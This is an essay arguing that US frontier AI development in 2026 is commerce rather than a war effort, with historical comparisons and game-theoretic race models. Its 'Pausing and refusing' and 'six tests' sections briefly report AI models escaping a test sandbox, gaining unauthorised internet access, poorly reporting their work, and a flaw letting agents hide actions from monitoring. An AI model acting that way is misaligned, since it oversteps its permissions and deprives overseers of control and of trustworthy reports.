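Secrecy made the priority system harder to use. The highest rating, AAA, would have drawn attention to a mysterious building project in Tennessee, so in July 1942 the project got AA-3, the same rating as other war construction. The AAA priority that Berg and Ho mention applied only to individual orders. In September 1942 the War Production Board let Groves assign AAA to anything he could not otherwise get in time. Other users had to justify each AAA order in detail, but Groves's Washington office issued its own and reported them within 24 hours. The Manhattan District called this arrangement the only one of its kind.

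The project used the AAA rating mainly to get past bottlenecks. By March 1946 its AAA orders had come to a little over $77 million, about 3.5 per cent of its total cost. But few other programmes could use the rating. Between October 1944 and February 1945 the project placed 41 per cent of all AAA orders in the war effort, or $9 million of $22 million, while the rest of the Army placed $5 million.

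Other users lost out as a result:

- **Workers.** In August 1944 a directive moved about 300 machinists from the main Allis-Chalmers plant to a plant that was behind on equipment for Oak Ridge.
- **Factory time.** The project reserved about 95 per cent of the capacity for machining alloy steel at Duriron, a valve maker in Ohio, at a time when producers of aviation fuel and ammunition chemicals also needed the company.
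- **Equipment.** Officials diverted a piece of manufacturing equipment that was about to go to the Soviet Union, an ally, and got Soviet agreement afterwards.
- **Electricity.** In an emergency, the public power agency in the north-west had to supply the plutonium plant before any other customer, whatever its contracts said. The emergency never came.

A top-priority rating could also become useless when too many orders carried it. In the spring of 1944, Thordarson, an electrical manufacturer in Chicago, had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the project. Each buyer insisted that its job mattered most to the war, and the factory had no way to choose between the orders. For about a year, officials from the project scheduled almost everything Thordarson made.

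Even the Manhattan Project could not take whatever it wanted. The magnets at Oak Ridge needed so much copper that making them would have seriously disrupted the production of artillery shells. The Army borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury and used that instead. It also collected some 4,000 used machine tools, including 70 from an aircraft factory on Long Island, where it stationed an officer to stop anyone else from removing them first.

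These examples come from a history written by people who benefited from the system, partly to show that they had tried not to disturb other war programmes. Their assurances on that point deserve some caution. Their admissions of disruption are more convincing, because they had little reason to exaggerate it.

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It officially ended when a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over on 31 December 1946, and the United States went on building nuclear weapons. An emergency programme can therefore leave behind a permanent industry after it formally ends.

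### The Apollo programme

Apollo was a peacetime programme with a rival, the Soviet Union. Congress agreed to pay for it in 1961, after the Soviets had put the first human into space. Stine argues that it succeeded partly because politicians turned a vague threat, Soviet dominance of space, into the specific goal of landing Americans on the Moon and bringing them home.

The state chose the goal of reaching the Moon and paid for the Apollo programme. It also had some power to compel suppliers, since President Kennedy gave Apollo's orders the highest national priority in April 1962. But the state did not ration consumer goods such as shoes for the programme, and Apollo's goal and launches were public.

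Companies built most of the hardware. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American also built the main spacecraft, and Grumman built the lunar module. By Stine's figures, the Saturn V and these spacecraft accounted for $12.3 billion of the programme's $19.4 billion, or nearly two-thirds. The companies sought profit, but they made parts of one system to the government's plan. Sebastien Laye writes in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated both Apollo and the Manhattan Project and seldom bought anything off the shelf.

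Stine agrees with Berg and Ho about the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, but puts Apollo's at 0.4 per cent, half of their 0.8. Much of the difference, but not all of it, arises because Berg and Ho count the whole of NASA. In 1966, the peak year, $3 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion went to Apollo, so on Stine's figures the whole agency cost about 0.6 per cent of GDP. Even if Stine rounded Apollo's share down from 0.45 per cent, NASA's would have been just under 0.7.

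This affects any estimate of an AI project's size that is based on Apollo. Berg and Ho put 0.8 per cent of today's GDP at $244 billion a year. Stine's figures give an equivalent of about $183 billion for all of NASA and $122 billion for Apollo alone. Peak shares also don't show how long the spending lasted. Apollo ran for 14 budget years and cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times the Manhattan Project's $22 billion over five years.

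Apollo reached its goal in July 1969 and flew its last lunar mission in December 1972. Spending had started to fall well before the first landing.

A government can spend heavily on a technology without mobilising. Stine compares Apollo with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis. That research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo. Politicians wanted it to reduce dependence on imported oil, lower prices and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The resulting technologies also had to sell to ordinary customers, whereas the government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket. Much of the political support for the research disappeared when oil prices fell in the 1980s.

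### Operation Warp Speed, the hard case

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between its health and defence departments. The goal was 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. That was roughly 0.06 per cent of US GDP that year, far below the share spent on either Apollo or the Manhattan Project at its peak.

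Officials backed six vaccines from separate companies or partnerships. The vaccines worked in several ways, so the failure of one method would not ruin the programme. Companies normally wait for good trial results before they manufacture on a large scale, because the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. The government took on some of that risk so that companies could start production during the trials.

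In December 2020 the Food and Drug Administration authorised two vaccines, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and BioNTech, each about 95 per cent effective in trials. Production was slower, and by the end of January companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

Some of the methods resembled those Groves had used. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of vaccine factories. Officials used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, and asked for 16 military staff to help with quality control at two sites until the companies could hire their own. But the ratings were meant to help vaccine makers get supplies, and officials did not tell the companies to merge or divide the work among themselves. Gregory Gillette, the programme's senior counsel, told DVIDS, the US military's news service, that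 several of the larger companies also had agreements to supply vaccines around the world. The companies could use the ratings only for American government orders.

Warp Speed is hard to classify because the state set the goal and paid, as in a mobilisation, while rival companies went on developing their own products and selling them to other governments, as in an ordinary market. Like Warp Speed, the Manhattan Project tried several methods at once, but Groves could cancel one or feed its output into another. No one had that authority over both Moderna and Pfizer, and whether their vaccines reached the public depended on trial results and a regulator.

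Warp Speed was a narrow mobilisation. The government mobilised money and supplies for the vaccine companies but did not mobilise the companies themselves. Governments buy vaccines every year without mobilising anyone, so a sceptic could reasonably call Warp Speed a large purchase. But the government also paid for factories to produce vaccines that might not work, and used emergency powers to move vaccine makers ahead of other customers for supplies, which governments do not usually do when they buy vaccines.

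The partnership was also brief. Officials renamed it and dissolved it on 31 December 2021, according to Inside Government Contracts' *New GAO Report HHS Faces Outstanding Issues as It Assumes Vaccine Responsibilities* (2022). The health department took over its remaining duties.

Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, thinks Operation Warp Speed is the model for AI, because a new Manhattan Project would not be feasible while private companies employ most of the leading researchers. He is certain that a similar programme could, within a year, produce AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. This seems far too confident. Warp Speed's managers could count doses and had an established way to test whether a vaccine worked, but Laye himself complains that definitions of advanced AI are vague and wants the government to start by setting clear ones.

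### Comparing the cases

In all four cases, the government chose the goal, paid for most of the work and could make suppliers put its orders first. These three features are the best evidence that a country has mobilised. Profit-seeking companies did much of the work in every case, so private companies building frontier AI could still be part of a mobilisation. Warp Speed shows that this is true even when companies compete. Secrecy varied from almost total to slight. Competition and secrecy mostly show what kind of mobilisation it is.

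| | War production, 1942–45 | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal** | President and Congress | President, with military and scientific advisers | President and Congress | Health and defence departments |
| **Who pays** | Federal government, whose total spending was about 40% of GDP | Federal government; 0.4% of GDP at peak | Federal government; 0.4% of GDP at peak, or about 0.6% for all of NASA | Federal government; about $13 billion by the end of 2020, or 0.06% of GDP |
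| **Power to compel** | Very strong: ratings, allotments, directives and rationing | Very strong over suppliers; Groves had to persuade the main contractors | Priority for its orders | Priority ratings on 18 supply contracts |
| **Competitors** | Separate companies, many with assigned work | Companies and laboratories with assigned parts of one project | Companies with assigned parts of one system | Rival companies with six competing vaccines |
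| **Secrecy** | Public programme with many military secrets | Extreme, even towards Congress | Slight | Slight, apart from commercial secrets |
| **What ends it** | Victory; the Board closes in November 1945 | Victory; a civilian commission takes over at the end of 1946 | Success in 1969; last Moon landing in 1972 | Working vaccines; the partnership dissolves in December 2021 |

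## Whether private AI competition resembles a war effort

Critics of the war comparison think that frontier AI lacks the main features that the four historical programmes shared. Put together, their argument is this:

1. AI companies set their own goals.
2. Private capital pays for the work.
3. The companies compete with one another at home.
4. They sell as widely as they can, even to the supposed rival.
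5. They can stop work, or refuse to do it.
6. Therefore frontier AI development is commerce and not a war effort.

Critics of the wartime comparison give different reasons for rejecting it. Lewis, in his essay for CEPA, describes dozens of private companies guided by markets and profit, and thinks their revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. An opinion article in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, calls AI and the atomic bomb "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it. The War on the Rocks essay adds that AI companies depend on getting their models to many people quickly, whereas states lock their nuclear weapons away.

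Most of the premises are factual claims that anyone can check. But the critics' conclusion also assumes, usually without saying so, that a commercial activity cannot be part of a war effort. General Electric's wartime order book casts doubt on that assumption, so the argument could fail even if all its stated premises are true.

### What the companies are trying to do

The largest spenders on AI describe it to their investors as a business. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted how often companies mentioned superintelligence when they presented their results in October, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google. Amazon talked instead about a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and a cloud business that could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years.

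In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public share sale. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Others see recursive self-improvement as the finish line of the AI race, but Anthropic presents it to shareholders as a way to stay competitive. The company also in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

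AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own goals, whereas Apollo's engineers worked towards a moon landing that the president and Congress had asked for. Politicians tend to endorse the companies' goals afterwards, in more warlike language.

### Who pays, and how much

In January 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, planned at least $640 billion of capital expenditure for the year. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported that their plans rose to about $725 billion after first-quarter earnings and to $745 billion by the end of July. In October, Fitzgerald put the total at $720–740 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion because some capacity from outside suppliers was late.

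The middle of the October range, $730 billion, compares with the present-day equivalents that Berg and Ho worked out for the Manhattan Project and Apollo as follows:

| | Present-day equivalent of peak year | Planned 2026 capex divided by that figure |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $122 billion | 730 ÷ 122 = 6.0 |
| Apollo (all of NASA) | $244 billion | 730 ÷ 244 = 3.0 |

These ratios overstate American spending on AI, because capex covers the companies' operations worldwide and not all of it is for AI. Most of it is, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), but Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. Some of the growth in capex also comes from higher prices rather than more computing power. Meta, for example, attributed one increase in its forecast to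 the rising price of components.

Even if only a third of the $730 billion were spent on AI in the United States, it would match Apollo's peak year (244 ÷ 730 = 33 per cent). A sixth would match the Manhattan Project's peak year.

Federal funding is small compared with the four companies' planned capex. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion is about 0.7 per cent of that total, and the full $58.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI and command systems would be 8 per cent.

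The four companies pay mainly out of what they earn from advertising, cloud computing, software and shopping. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations brought in. These figures come from *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish investment site. In the same months of 2025 the companies had $144.3 billion left over after such spending. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares.

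Developers without another business to fund them, such as search or retail, rely on investors and, increasingly, on customers. Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding, more than Berg and Ho's present-day figure for the Manhattan Project's most expensive year. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier. The company nearly covered its running costs in those six months, with an operating loss of $693 million.

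That growth is extraordinary, but the revenue is still small next to the spending. At $2 billion a day, the four large companies would spend the equivalent of Anthropic's half-year revenue in about eight days. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic itself has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Investors are betting that sales will keep growing very fast. They may be wrong, but they are risking their own money, so the premise that private capital pays is true.

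### Rivals that supply one another

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same business customers. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Astra model in November 2026, it said the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading a few days later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

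The same companies also do a great deal of business with their competitors. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, under terms that run into 2029, for computing power from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic will also spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

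The result looks a little like wartime production, in that one company's equipment serves another company's project. But the War Production Board could order a factory to give a customer priority. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, had loudly criticised the leading AI developers, and he began selling them computing power because the price was good, not because he was ordered to.

### Chips for the supposed enemy

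AI companies sell to almost anyone who will pay. In the year to the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers, including more than half of the Fortune 500, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue. One exception is Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which the company at first gave only to trusted users so that they could fix security flaws before hackers found them.

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about how such chips reach China despite the restrictions. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In November 2025 he had told an interviewer that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China,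 according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

Smuggling is only one way around the rules. Scott's opening statement, published in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, also covered intermediaries in other countries and remote access. He cited reports that Chinese developers were using the internet to access advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Remote access gives a developer the computing power without the chip ever entering China.

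Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that US authorities were investigating for smuggling. In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a list of companies not to supply. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security. Huang denied in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

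House committees had questioned Huang and the general counsel in private earlier that week. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Nvidia had probably had "controls like a video game chip making company". Mast meant this as a criticism, but it also supports the critics of the war comparison. If he is right, Nvidia checked its customers as a seller of graphics cards does rather than as an arms manufacturer must.

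Even so, American companies are not free to supply China. The law forbids the sales that matter most, and Congress was investigating because it wanted the law to work. The committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department administers the export rules, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Nvidia would probably sell more in China if it could. Huang's first principle for American leadership is that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, which would also suit Nvidia's commercial interests. But he accepts that the government sets the policy.

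Technology also flows from China to the United States. American companies, including some in the Fortune 500, are using Chinese open-weight models to save money, according to the Hindustan Times opinion article *AI wars*. Countries at war do not usually let their companies choose an enemy's product because it is cheaper.

### Pausing and refusing

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed environment for testing models. Heath (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

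In September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

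In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

OpenAI's managers made these decisions. A factory with a top-priority government order in 1943 could not have set it aside for a few weeks because its managers doubted the product. Companies can also refuse the state as a customer, as Anthropic did when it resisted some military uses of its models, although it lost a Pentagon contract.

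Stopping for longer is harder. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to control its speed. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to let evaluators in as well. But letting evaluators in is the only part of the proposal that Anthropic has committed to on its own. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

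A company is therefore legally free to stop but has strong commercial reasons not to. This pressure differs from a government order, although it may feel similar to an engineer who wants another month to test a model. Amodei has also asked for the state to have more power over companies like his, calling in a June essay for government intervention to stop companies from releasing risky models.

### The replies

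People who defend the war comparison can point to the scale of the spending, which in their view already makes AI a national effort. TechRadar (2026) puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at about $36 billion in today's money and Apollo's at $250–300 billion. The four companies plan to spend more than twice the combined total in 2026 alone.

The amount shows how important AI has become to the American economy, but not who is in charge. Private investors paid for much of America's railway building in the nineteenth century, which took a larger share of the economy than the atomic bomb project did but is not usually called a war effort. The AI money is also divided among rivals. Berg and Ho estimated that putting America's computing resources under one organisation would give it four or five times what the largest project has. A government in a hurry would be unlikely to pay for several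 versions of the same thing. AI spending is also on the scale of a very large project rather than a war economy, since $730 billion is about 2.4 per cent of the GDP implied by Berg and Ho's figures, while federal spending during the Second World War was around 40 per cent.

A better reply is that profit also drove war production, as the historical cases show. AI companies' desire to make money therefore does not by itself show that AI is not a war effort, and critics such as Lewis rely heavily on the profit motive.

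The source of the profit matters more. Most of General Electric's orders in early 1943 had a high government priority, and the atomic bomb had only one possible buyer. No single customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together made up about a quarter. If the government stopped buying from Anthropic, the company would still have a business, whereas a wartime contractor with one customer would not have survived losing it.

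AI companies also invoke national security. Huang told the Senate that "America must win the global AI competition" and called this imperative for national security. Senators can fairly object when a company talks like this to ask Washington for something, then calls itself an ordinary business when Washington wants something back. Scott told the hearing that the race was "not simply about market share" and asked whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

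That is a good reason to hold Nvidia to its word, but it is poor evidence of mobilisation. Lewis observes that people usually declare an arms race to get something, such as more spending, and a company's talk of winning deserves the same suspicion. Huang told the senators that he had not understood Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. If Nvidia had already been part of a war effort, its managers would presumably have known this.

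The state's help for AI is harder to dismiss as evidence that the competition resembles a war effort. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Government departments buy AI systems, and export rules make it harder for Chinese competitors to get chips. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. He sees the industry as vital to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market. In September he signed a voluntary accord on AI regulation with the heads of six companies, including Altman, Amodei, Musk and Huang. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors.

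Governments have helped favoured industries for centuries, though, in war and in peace. A faster permit lets a company do what it already wanted to do, whereas in a mobilisation the state can make the company do something else. Export controls come closer to mobilisation because they block sales that Nvidia would like to make. But they only limit where Nvidia can sell, without dictating what it produces or whose orders it fills first. Governments also restrict weapons sales in peacetime.

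The last reply is that commerce may only be the first stage. *AI wars* argues that developers could lose either way. If superintelligence never arrives, they will have wasted vast sums, and if it does, Washington may insist on monopolising it for safety and geopolitical reasons. This is quite possible and resembles what Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024, but it is still a forecast, and the government could instead try to stop development. Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI treated as a national emergency so that the country stops building superintelligence, and has proposed a permanent ban.

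### Frontier AI on the six tests

Frontier developers keep many secrets, but these are commercial. Anthropic's 400-page prospectus listed its revenue, losses and deals with suppliers. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, would not have let outsiders publish weaknesses they had found at Oak Ridge, but in October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. One of these could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI reported that it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

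The build-out also resembles ordinary business in that investors could end it. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey from November in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capex within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase it. The article also cites a more encouraging survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budgets. The spending can continue for years if customers keep paying, with no victory to bring it to a close, but if they stop, shareholders can end it without the president's approval.

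| Test | Frontier AI in the United States, late 2026 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal** | Company managers, with encouragement from politicians | Business |
| **Who pays** | Investors, customers and the companies' other businesses | Business |
| **Power to compel** | The state blocks some exports but does not direct production | Business, with a wartime element |
| **Competitors** | Rivals compete, and rent computing power from one another | Business |
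| **Secrecy** | Commercial secrets, with some outside review | Business |
| **What ends it** | Weak sales, doubtful investors or a new law | Business |

The premises about goals, private money and domestic competition are well supported. The claim that companies sell even to the supposed rival is too broad. American chips do reach Chinese developers, but the US government forbids much of this trade and is trying to stop it. Companies can pause work or refuse a customer, but only briefly or by accepting some loss.

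Frontier AI development in the United States in 2026 is not a war effort, because the state neither directs the work nor pays for most of it. The profit motive is the wrong reason for that conclusion. If Congress funded the programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed, and officials used priority orders to decide who got chips and electricity, frontier AI would become a war effort even though the same companies could still make a profit.

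## Why competitors take risks: a model of firms and states

Companies can take the sort of risks that people associate with a war effort without being part of one. A developer that expects a competitor to release a better model next month has a reason to cut its testing short, whether the competitor is in San Francisco or Beijing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a simple mathematical model of competing "teams", which could be companies or countries.

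### The race model

The rules are these:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.
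- If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e. The number e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one has a lead. The leader's safety level follows in five steps:

1. The leader chooses a safety level, s. To overtake it, the follower must choose a level just below s − lead.
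2. If the follower overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − lead, so that is also its expected payoff.
3. If the follower holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower expects s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − lead is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.
5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses lead/e, or 1 if lead/e is greater than 1.

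Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it works out as follows:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Follower's payoff from holding back | Follower's payoff from overtaking | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

If war language raises enmity, it makes disaster more likely even if nobody's technology changes. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, e, but the five-step derivation uses only the follower's. A leader with no ill will towards anyone would still cut its precautions to stay ahead of a follower willing to gamble. If the United States leads China, American talk of winning a war would increase the risk in this model by making Chinese leaders more afraid of an American victory. The model can't be used to determine whether speeches actually have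 that effect, because that depends on politics.

Enmity between AI companies is probably well below 1. Anthropic rents computing power from a competitor, which few governments would do with an enemy. But the risk depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, and companies' leads can be very small, so a close commercial race can be as dangerous as a race between enemies. For example, two companies with an enmity of 0.25 and a lead of 0.05 have the same 80 per cent risk of disaster as two hostile states with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2.

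The number of teams matters too. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and everyone knows them, the formulas in the paper give these average risks:

- five teams with an enmity of 0.5: 67 per cent
- two teams with an enmity of 0.5: 42 per cent
- two teams with an enmity of 1: 67 per cent

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. But merging companies into two national teams would gain nothing if it also turned commercial rivals into enemies. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also counts against having many developers. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers in this model shifts effort towards speed.

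### What the model leaves out

The model is useful for showing the direction of competitive pressure, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or put OpenAI's precautions on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also omits several things that would counteract that pressure.

Regulation is the easiest factor to add to the model. If the law forbids any safety level below 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its level to 0.7, because the follower could overtake only by breaking the law. The risk then falls to 30 per cent, whether enmity is 0.5 or 1. A legal minimum of 0.8 would remove the risk. Firms and states differ here because a government can impose such a minimum on every company in its territory, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China.

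Customers also restrain companies more than they restrain states. In the model, the only penalty for carelessness is a disaster that hits every team equally. But a company whose product fails may also lose business to a more careful competitor, which gives it a selfish reason to hold back an AI model, as OpenAI did in 2026.

Real teams are also unsure how capable they and their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance can make everyone safer. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the average risk is zero if neither team knows either capability, compared with 42 per cent if both teams know both. Knowledge can increase risk because a team that knows it is only just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. The paper does not cover the more realistic case in which teams have rough and partly wrong estimates.

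In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) add that the model does not explain why players invest in the race at all. Its teams also compete only once, and repeated competition can change the result a great deal.

### When rivals can respond

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when profit-seeking companies would slow down voluntarily. They modelled two companies that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies can. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

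Whether the companies race depends on the effective rate of disaster and three other numbers. α is how fast a company's own progress raises its profit, β is how fast a rival's progress lowers it, and g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at top speed is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between these two values, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

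One example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective rate of disaster is 0.9, and both companies would do better if both slowed down. But a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. If companies can hide new models for long enough before releasing them, one that cheats can build a lasting lead before anyone responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would help. The two results are compatible because they apply to contests with different numbers of rounds. In a single contest, a team that knows its rival's position can see how much safety it must give up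 to win. In a long one, it can also punish a rival that speeds up, which gives the rival less reason to do so.

Rivalry is less clearly harmful here as well. A higher β lowers the first cutoff, so restraint becomes possible at lower levels of risk, provided the risk doesn't depend on how far AI gets ahead of safety. Companies gain less from racing together when each one's progress hurts the other more. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they wrote the model for companies that care only about profit.

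*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a game of this kind for money. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a large prize, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything. In the riskiest version, the chance of this was 90 per cent for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe and 45 per cent for one who had done so half the time.

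The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. But in an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. The main link between a player's position and Unsafe choices was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Reckless players in this game harmed only themselves, which is closer to a company releasing a faulty product than to a disaster that affects everyone.

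In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with up to five players. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could state the rules but lost track of the score, so their choices are poor evidence about how anyone would behave in a real race.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

In all these models somebody keeps developing AI, and the players choose how carefully or how fast. States may also have to choose whether to build superintelligence at all. People who think a race is inevitable usually describe that choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained, and races only if it expects the other to race.

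Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate the trust dilemma with the payoffs in the first two rows below. (Their own table fits their description only if the column player's number comes first.) Changing one number, the payoff for racing alone, turns it into a prisoner's dilemma:

| A state's choice | Payoff if its rival is restrained | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
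| Restraint | 10 | 0 |
| Racing, in a trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| Racing, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 1 |

The kind of game that states are in therefore depends on how good it would be to build superintelligence alone. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates this from the chance of disaster. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm from losing control of the AI and q the probability of losing control. If neither side builds, each gets 0. Building alone is tempting only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, q must be below 10 per cent. Several heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the risk at about that level or higher.

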